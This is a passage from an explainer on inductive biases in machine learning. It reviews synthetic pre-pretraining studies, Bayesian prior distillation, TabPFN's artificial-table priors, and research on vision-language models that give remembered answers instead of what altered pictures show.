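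Jiang and colleagues also found which parts of the network carried the benefit. A transformer's attention layers alternate with layers called MLPs, which process each token separately. They kept the taught weights in one kind of layer and reset the rest to random values. Keeping the attention layers worked best for pure code, while keeping the MLPs worked best for natural language, where the model then needed only 42 per cent of the text. The natural-language result is puzzling because researchers often think MLPs store a model's facts, and sorted lists contain no facts about the world.

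Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used formal logic. From 247 rules of inference, they generated chains of reasoning and trained a model to produce the next step. For example, if G implies Q, F implies P, and at least one of G and F is true, then at least one of Q and P is true. A model with 254 million weights trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of this, followed by 100 billion tokens of educational web text. It reached an average of 80 per cent on 17 language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the first stage. These are the final scores:

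| First stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting, merging and removing duplicates | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 80.3% |
| Logic | 87.4% |

The comparison may favour the first stages somewhat, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first stage reached 80 per cent. Each score also comes from a single training run. Training on logic first improved the model's general text prediction by less than 1 per cent, but it had a lasting effect on the network's internal organisation. The network's activity varied along fewer independent directions, and Cheng and colleagues could remove about a third of its weights before its accuracy fell to that of the complete model without a first stage.

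### Do the gains survive larger training runs?

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion weights. After 21 billion tokens of training, a first stage of crossing brackets had raised the average score on ten general tests by 0.8 points with 500 million weights, 1.4 points with 1 billion and 1.3 points with 3 billion. A first stage of ordinary text made little difference. In a longer run with 3 billion weights, the model trained first on brackets scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the model without them did after 84 billion. With 7 billion weights, the gain averaged 0.6 points.

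The brackets didn't reliably improve models' grammar, which Hu and colleagues had expected them to teach. They did help models repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the brackets teach a model to find a particular earlier symbol, as it must to match a closing bracket with its opening one. In line with this, they got almost the same gain from cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. These have no nested structure, but the model has to look up each cell's earlier state.

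Dividing the ordinary tokens saved by the artificial tokens spent gives a marginal rate of substitution for each study:

| First-stage data | Weights in the model | Artificial tokens | Ordinary tokens saved | Rate | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | 160 million | 33 million | 230 million | 7 | loss |
| Sorting and similar tasks | 124 million | 2.1 million | 295 million | 140 | loss |
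| Merging lists | 1.3 billion | 82 million | 2.1 billion | 26 | loss |
| Logic | 254 million | 2.5 billion | 36 billion | 14 | test scores |
| Crossing brackets | 3 billion | 1 billion | at least 21 billion | at least 20 | test scores |

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, tested whether these rates hold generally enough to justify spending some of a language model's training compute on artificial data. They fixed the total compute and gave up to 10 per cent of it to a first stage of brackets, cellular automata, a retrieval task or code. None of these first stages led to a lower loss on text than spending all the compute on text. This was true even with only 100 million tokens of text, which had to be repeated many times, and with a model of 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens.

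One reason for the disagreement may be the random weights that the comparison models start from. Stern and colleagues repeated an experiment by Dan Lee and colleagues in which training first on cellular automata lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 5.4 per cent. They then reduced the spread of the random starting values in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without the first stage by 9.0 per cent, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. Apparently the artificial data mostly made up for a poor choice of random weights.

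A first stage did help when text was scarce and the stage's compute was added to the text budget rather than taken from it. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, training first on either brackets or automata lowered the loss, even compared with the best random start. With 1 billion tokens, the gain disappeared, much as ConViT's advantage shrank with more photographs.

The gains that Yamaguchi and colleagues found at 100 billion tokens don't fit this pattern. Yamaguchi's team judged models by test scores, which a bias towards retrieval could raise without changing the loss much, but Stern and colleagues found no consistent gain in test scores either. Stern's team also points out that Yamaguchi's team used only one scheme for the random weights. Repeating the large runs with several schemes would show how much of the gain remains.

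### Too much, or the wrong kind

Training longer on artificial data can make results worse. When Hu and colleagues trained models on crossing brackets before web text, loss on the web text was lowest with 500 steps of brackets, the shortest first stage they tried. Jiang and colleagues found that training on removing duplicates and merging lists helped most when the model had learned the task moderately well, while sorting kept helping as the model got better at it.

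The amount of early training may also explain why two studies got conflicting results with the task of removing duplicates. The task helped in experiments by Jiang and colleagues, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it lowered test scores by 7.2 points. They suggest that the task is the wrong kind, because a model can solve it by recording which symbols have appeared, without finding any particular earlier one. But they also used about a billion tokens of it, hundreds of times as many as Jiang and colleagues needed for their gains.

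Whether the taught bias is correct depends on the later task. Jiang and colleagues found that training small networks first on nested brackets of four types raised their accuracy on a retrieval task from 11 to 98 per cent, but lowered their accuracy at adding numbers with reversed digits from 76 to 36 per cent. Training first on cellular automata left retrieval at 11 per cent and raised reversed addition to 91 per cent.

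A first stage can even teach a helpful bias and a harmful one at the same time. A network first trained to copy sequences scored 19 per cent on the retrieval task when it kept all the weights from that stage, but 99 per cent when it kept only those in the attention layers. What the other layers had learned must therefore have hurt its performance.

The main training may also erase the bias. Stern and colleagues found that models began to lose their skill at the artificial task as soon as they switched to text. The bias may outlast the skill, because a model could forget how to close brackets and still be better at retrieval. Mixing the artificial data into the text throughout training preserved the skill but didn't significantly improve the loss on text.

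### Transferring a Bayesian prior

Training on brackets is an indirect way to get good starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) searched for such weights directly in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They wanted a network with the same prior as a Bayesian learner designed by Yang and Piantadosi. This prior covers artificial languages built from a few simple operations, and gives a higher probability to languages that need fewer operations. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

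Their method is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In each round, it draws a language from the prior and two sets of strings from that language. It trains a copy of the network on one set, measures the copy's errors on the other, and adjusts the original network's weights so that the next copy would make fewer errors after the same training. After 25,000 rounds, the original network's weights are a starting point from which a network can quickly learn the kinds of language that the prior favours.

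McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages kept out of this process. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, and about a tenth as many as the same network with random starting weights. It learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week. This speed made it practical to train the network on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, which would have been impractical with the Bayesian learner. The network learned some aspects of English better than a standard network did, including recursion, where phrases contain other phrases.

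*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that good starting weights are not a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data for as long as it learns, but nothing in the network's training pulls it back toward its starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network for only 6 to 15 passes over the smaller sets of examples, and when Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it overfitted. Stopping early can act like a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, but the strength of the bias then depends on when someone chooses to stop.

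They also tested the network on a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, it correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 As, which means it had learned more than the strings it saw. With more than 38 As it predicted the end too early, so it hadn't learned to count. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for any length. McCoy and Griffiths had missed this difference because their score considered only the 25 most common strings.

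### A prior made of artificial tables

A taught bias can't wear off if the weights never change again. TabPFN, a network that predicts one column of a table from the others, works this way. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), it trained on about 130 million artificial tables. A program generates each table's rows from randomly chosen rules for how the columns depend on one another. The network is given some complete rows and has to predict the missing entry in others. After training, a user can give it a real table, such as past loans with their outcomes and some new applications, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training.

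The generator of the tables serves as the network's prior. Suppose half the artificial tables record flips of a fair coin and half record flips of a coin that always lands heads. A fair coin gives three heads in a row one time in eight, so eight out of nine tables that begin with three heads come from the always-heads coin. The fourth flip is heads in 17 out of 18 of these tables. A network that minimises its log loss over many such tables will learn to assign heads a probability of 17/18 after three heads, the same probability that a Bayesian learner with equal priors on the two coins would calculate.

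But this network will predict badly if a real coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Every training table with a tail in it came from the fair coin, so if the network has learned its task perfectly, it will predict a 50 per cent chance of heads after the first tail, however many heads follow. Its bias against other coins is hard, because the generator never produced any.

TabPFN's generator is far more varied. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes it as a mixture of random neural networks and structural causal models, which calculate each column from some of the others plus noise. According to the review, TabPFN's predictions can become less accurate and its stated probabilities less reliable if real credit data don't follow such patterns. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN's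 designers intended the original version for at most 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns, and that it did less well on columns of categories, such as occupation.

*Shaping the Prior* (2026) gives evidence that a mismatch between generated and real tables reduces accuracy. It kept the architecture, training method and compute the same and changed only the generator. Real tables have gaps, misleading correlations, and differences between training cases and later ones. Models trained on generated tables that imitated these problems made consistently better predictions on real tables than models trained on tables from simpler generators.

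Other designers have widened the generator in different ways. TabICL, a similar network described in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), also trains on tables whose rules come from decision trees, which should suit real tables with abrupt changes. *Mitra* (2025) found that a generator is most useful in a mixture if its tables are varied and networks trained on the other generators predict them poorly. A network trained on that generator alone should also do well on real tables, so designers still need real data to check the bias.

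In theory, widening the generator does little harm. If a tenth of the artificial tables are of a new kind, an ideal network's total log loss on a table of the old kind rises by at most 0.11, as it did for the oatmeal learner that kept 10 per cent of its probability for other rules. On a table of the new kind, its total log loss is at most 2.3 higher than that of an ideal network trained only on that kind.

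## When does a trained model trust its expectations over the evidence?

Training can give a model a useful bias, but it can also give it expectations that override the evidence in unusual cases. For example, vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are trained on many images of four-legged dogs. When someone shows such a model a picture of a five-legged dog and asks how many legs it has, the model often answers four. This mistake is more likely when the expectation is strong or the picture is unclear, but it also happens with clear pictures.

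### Changing one detail

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element in pictures of things that almost everyone knows, such as by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but their accuracy on the altered pictures averaged 17.05 per cent.

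To find out whether the models were remembering or just counting badly, Vo and colleagues fixed an expected answer for each question in advance, such as three for the Adidas stripes. The bias rate is the share of all answers that match this expected answer when it is wrong. Poor counting would spread the answers over several numbers, but the average bias rate was 75.70 per cent:

| Task | Correct | Bias rate |
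|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars and stripes of flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces in the starting position | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The last two tasks differ from the rest. The illusion questions have yes/no answers and include unaltered illusions, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the grids, the expected answer comes from the surrounding cells, not from memory. On the other five tasks, the models answered correctly 9 per cent of the time and gave the remembered answer 87 per cent of the time. The bias rate therefore measures the direction of the bias and how often it determines the answer, but not how many counterexamples it would take to overcome it.

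Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38 per cent and lowered the bias rate to 35 per cent, so the background had apparently helped trigger the remembered answer. But accuracy rose only half as much as the bias rate fell, so many of the remembered answers were replaced by other wrong ones. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on the picture raised accuracy by just 1.9 points.

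The bias rate fell as models wrote more reasoning before answering, while accuracy rose to about 40 per cent and then declined. These are only correlations, and models may write more about questions that are harder for them. In a separate test, o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures with software tools. It used the tools on only 30 per cent of the questions, but got 52 per cent of those right, compared with 25 per cent overall.

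### Results from 2026

These scores are now out of date. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, averaged 31 per cent, with 85 per cent on chess pieces but 5 per cent on animals. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on a new set of 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same subject twice, once with the usual number of some part and once with an unusual number, such as a rabbit with two ears and then with four.

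The models averaged 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent, but these scores come from the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The usual count made up 77 per cent of the models' errors on altered pictures. The models gave the usual count about two-thirds of the time when a part was missing, but only 22 to 36 per cent of the time when there were extra parts.

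The rise from 17 to 49.5 per cent does not measure progress, because CounterCount uses different pictures, mostly small counts, and four answer options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. A high score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a model is counting. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on those, at 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on the altered pictures, where Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 64.6 per cent.

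The effect of model size is unclear. Within most model families in CounterCount, larger models did better on altered pictures and gave the usual count less often, but Vo and colleagues had found higher bias rates in the larger versions of two earlier families.

CounterCount does not include the strongest models of late 2026, and most of its tests were run with reasoning switched off, so it probably understates what current systems can do. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on pictures of odd scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of the expected parrot. The models kept the answer that the picture supports 83 to 91 per cent of the time when it was cropped to the unexpected object, but only 30 to 51 per cent of the time when given a random crop of the same size. These models can therefore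 use the unexpected object, but the test doesn't measure how often they overlook it in an uncropped picture.

### Clear pictures and strong expectations

Vankadaru and DuTell also studied 11 open models to find out what decides between the two answers. They measured the strength of an expectation by how strongly a model preferred the expected answer without any picture. They measured clarity by how much blur or noise they had added. The results roughly followed

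log-odds of the picture's answer = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the expectation) + c

where a, b and c are constants fitted for each model. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so a given amount of blur has the same proportional effect whatever the expectation. If it cuts the odds of the picture's answer from 4:1 to 2:1 when the expectation is weak, it cuts them from 1:1 to 1:2 when the expectation is strong. The probability falls from 80 to 67 per cent in the first case and from 50 to 33 per cent in the second.

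A Bayesian learner also multiplies the odds from its prior by the odds from the evidence. But Vankadaru and DuTell didn't test whether the models give the prior and the evidence the right weights. The two factors together explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation in the answers, so most of what decides a particular case is still unknown.

Changing a model's expectation can change its answer even when the evidence stays the same. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives ten examples in which a question was reworded without changing its meaning or the picture. In one, the new wording lowered the prior probability of "paddle" from 94 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and the model's answer changed from "paddle" to "dog". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often rewording changes the answer.

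People also fall back on expectations when they have too little evidence. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people pictures of animals for different lengths of time. Those who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds counted its legs correctly half the time and gave the usual number 34 per cent of the time. With two seconds, they were right 94 per cent of the time and gave the usual number 5 per cent.

### Is the evidence missing or unused?

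A model may give the remembered answer because it can't extract the right one from the picture, or because it doesn't use what it has extracted. Vo and colleagues investigated this in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, by training a simple classifier on the output of its vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95 per cent of the time, but the complete model was right only 50 per cent of the time because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

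The information was therefore present, but expectation may not explain the whole gap. On pictures of four or five plain rectangles, the classifier was right 99 per cent of the time and the complete model 66 per cent. Rectangles have no usual number to remember, so this model also had trouble counting.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that in two models, correct answers went with more attention to the parts to be counted, by 35 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. They then tried several ways to make models use the picture more. These are the average gains in accuracy on altered pictures:

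| Change | Models | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 |
| Switch on reasoning | 4 | 3.8 |
| Strengthen attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | 3.3 |

The last figure uses the best of 12 settings for each model, so it is probably optimistic. These gains support the idea that models neglect some of the evidence, but they explain only a small part of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures.

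Some small models do much better when they have to locate what they count. Moondream, which has 2 billion weights, lists the position of each item, and Vo and colleagues took the length of that list as its answer. It was correct for 74 per cent of the altered animals, compared with 2 per cent for the five leading models, but it scored zero on the odd cells in the grids.

### Sixteen worked examples

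The strongest evidence that models have ability they don't use comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Before each question, they put worked examples in the prompt, each showing another picture with the same kind of question and the correct answer. This doesn't change the model's weights. The examples covered the possible answers as evenly as possible, so a model couldn't do well just by repeating the most common one.

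With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights, gained 27.2 points on pictures that contradict an expectation and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught it how to format its answers, one would expect more similar gains. The smaller models generally gained less on the contradictory pictures:

| Task | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
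|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count an animal's legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Name an animal's colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Name a traffic sign's shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Say which way an object faces | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Say where one object is relative to another | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

(For the largest model, the five gains average about 23 points, somewhat below the overall figure that Wang and colleagues report.)

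Vo and colleagues concluded that examples don't help, but they used only two, one showing a normal animal and the other a five-legged one. Even these raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals from 10 to 25 per cent, while o4-mini stayed below 2 per cent. Some of o4-mini's answers contained doubts about whether the examples were labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier result to too few examples with too little variety, which seems plausible for GPT-4.1 but may not fully explain o4-mini's accuracy.

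### Recalling and counting

Wang and colleagues interpret the gains as a shift between two methods that the model already has. It can recognise the animal and recall the usual number of legs, or it can find the legs and count them. If w is the weight on counting, then

chance of a right answer = w × (accuracy of counting) + (1 − w) × (accuracy of recalling)

Suppose counting is right 80 per cent of the time on any picture, while recalling is always right on ordinary pictures and always wrong on altered ones. With a weight of 10 per cent on counting, the model gets 98 per cent of ordinary pictures and 8 per cent of altered ones right. If examples raise the weight to 90 per cent, it gets 82 per cent of ordinary pictures and 72 per cent of altered ones right. But if counting is right only 30 per cent of the time, raising the weight to 90 per cent means the model gets only 37 per cent of ordinary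 pictures and 27 per cent of altered ones right.

Measurements inside the models fit this account. After 16 examples, the models paid less attention to the parts of the picture that identify the animal and more to the parts that show its legs. When Wang and colleagues blocked the identifying parts without giving any examples, the 32-billion-weight model's accuracy at counting legs rose from 32 to 46 per cent. Blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28 per cent.

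Many of the examples show altered animals, so they may also help because the model learns from them that such animals are common in this test. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues instead used examples that asked the model to count plain shapes. Accuracy on animals rose from 32 to 44 per cent, compared with 54 per cent with the usual examples, so practice at counting gave about half the usual improvement even without any altered animals. The other half could come from learning that altered animals are common, or from examples that look more like the test pictures.

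A few examples can get a model to use a visual skill it already has, but they don't reliably improve a weak one. The gains were smaller for altered animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested counting with 8 to 16 plain shapes, where there is no expectation to overcome. Examples improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others, including 10 and 15.

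### Examples that contradict learned meanings

A similar conflict arises in text-only models when the examples in a prompt reverse the usual meaning of labels. The prompt might label favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", then ask for the label of a new review. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models could follow the reversed labels, while small ones kept to the usual meanings.

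Size made a similar difference in the picture tests, but the conflict there is different. The evidence against the model's expectation is in the new picture, and the examples mainly show that the model should use it, whereas in the text test the examples themselves are the evidence against the learned meaning. A small model may therefore fail the picture test because it counts badly. Trouble reading the input is less likely to explain its failure with reversed labels, since the reviews are usually easy to read.

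Following examples more closely also makes a model easier to mislead. Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in 32 examples of simple pictures so that they no longer matched the pictures. The largest model's accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent, while a model with 2 billion weights stayed at about 63 per cent. Shuffled labels, unlike reversed ones, contain no rule to learn, so the drop shows only that the large model is sensitive to its examples and isn't evidence that it learned a new meaning.

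Language models often answer from memory when a passage in the prompt contradicts a fact they have learned, according to the research that Vankadaru and DuTell review. They are more likely to follow the passage if it is coherent and convincing, or if their expectation is weak. This resembles the results for pictures, where clarity and the strength of the expectation both mattered.

### The cost on ordinary pictures

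The expectation that causes these errors is right about nearly every ordinary picture. Suppose a model can identify the number of legs in a picture correctly 95 per cent of the time, like the classifier that Vo and colleagues trained. If only one photograph in 1,000 shows an animal with an unusual number of legs, always giving the usual number would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Relying on the picture would lead to more mistakes than that unless more than 5 per cent of the animals were unusual. In Turney's simulation, whether instinct helped also depended on how often the built-in answer was wrong compared with how often the evidence was misleading.

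In the counting task, the worked examples raised the largest model's accuracy by 29.4 points on altered animals but lowered it by 6.3 points on ordinary ones. They would improve its overall accuracy only if more than about 18 per cent of the pictures were altered. On the other four tasks, the examples slightly improved the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures too.

Other corrections can introduce as many errors as they fix. Vankadaru and DuTell tested LLaVA-1.5 on yes/no questions about natural photographs, changing its internal activity to push it away from the answer it gave without a picture. Accuracy rose by 13.6 points where that answer was wrong but fell by 11.8 points where it was right, and overall accuracy dropped slightly. The correction shifted the model's answers without making it better at telling when its answer without a picture was wrong.

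Overall accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight. Vankadaru and DuTell point out that unexpected cases often matter most, such as an abnormal finding in a medical scan or an unusual obstacle on the road. If missing an unusual case is 100 times as serious as misreading an ordinary one, a reading that is right 95 per cent of the time is worth relying on even if only one case in 1,900 is unusual.
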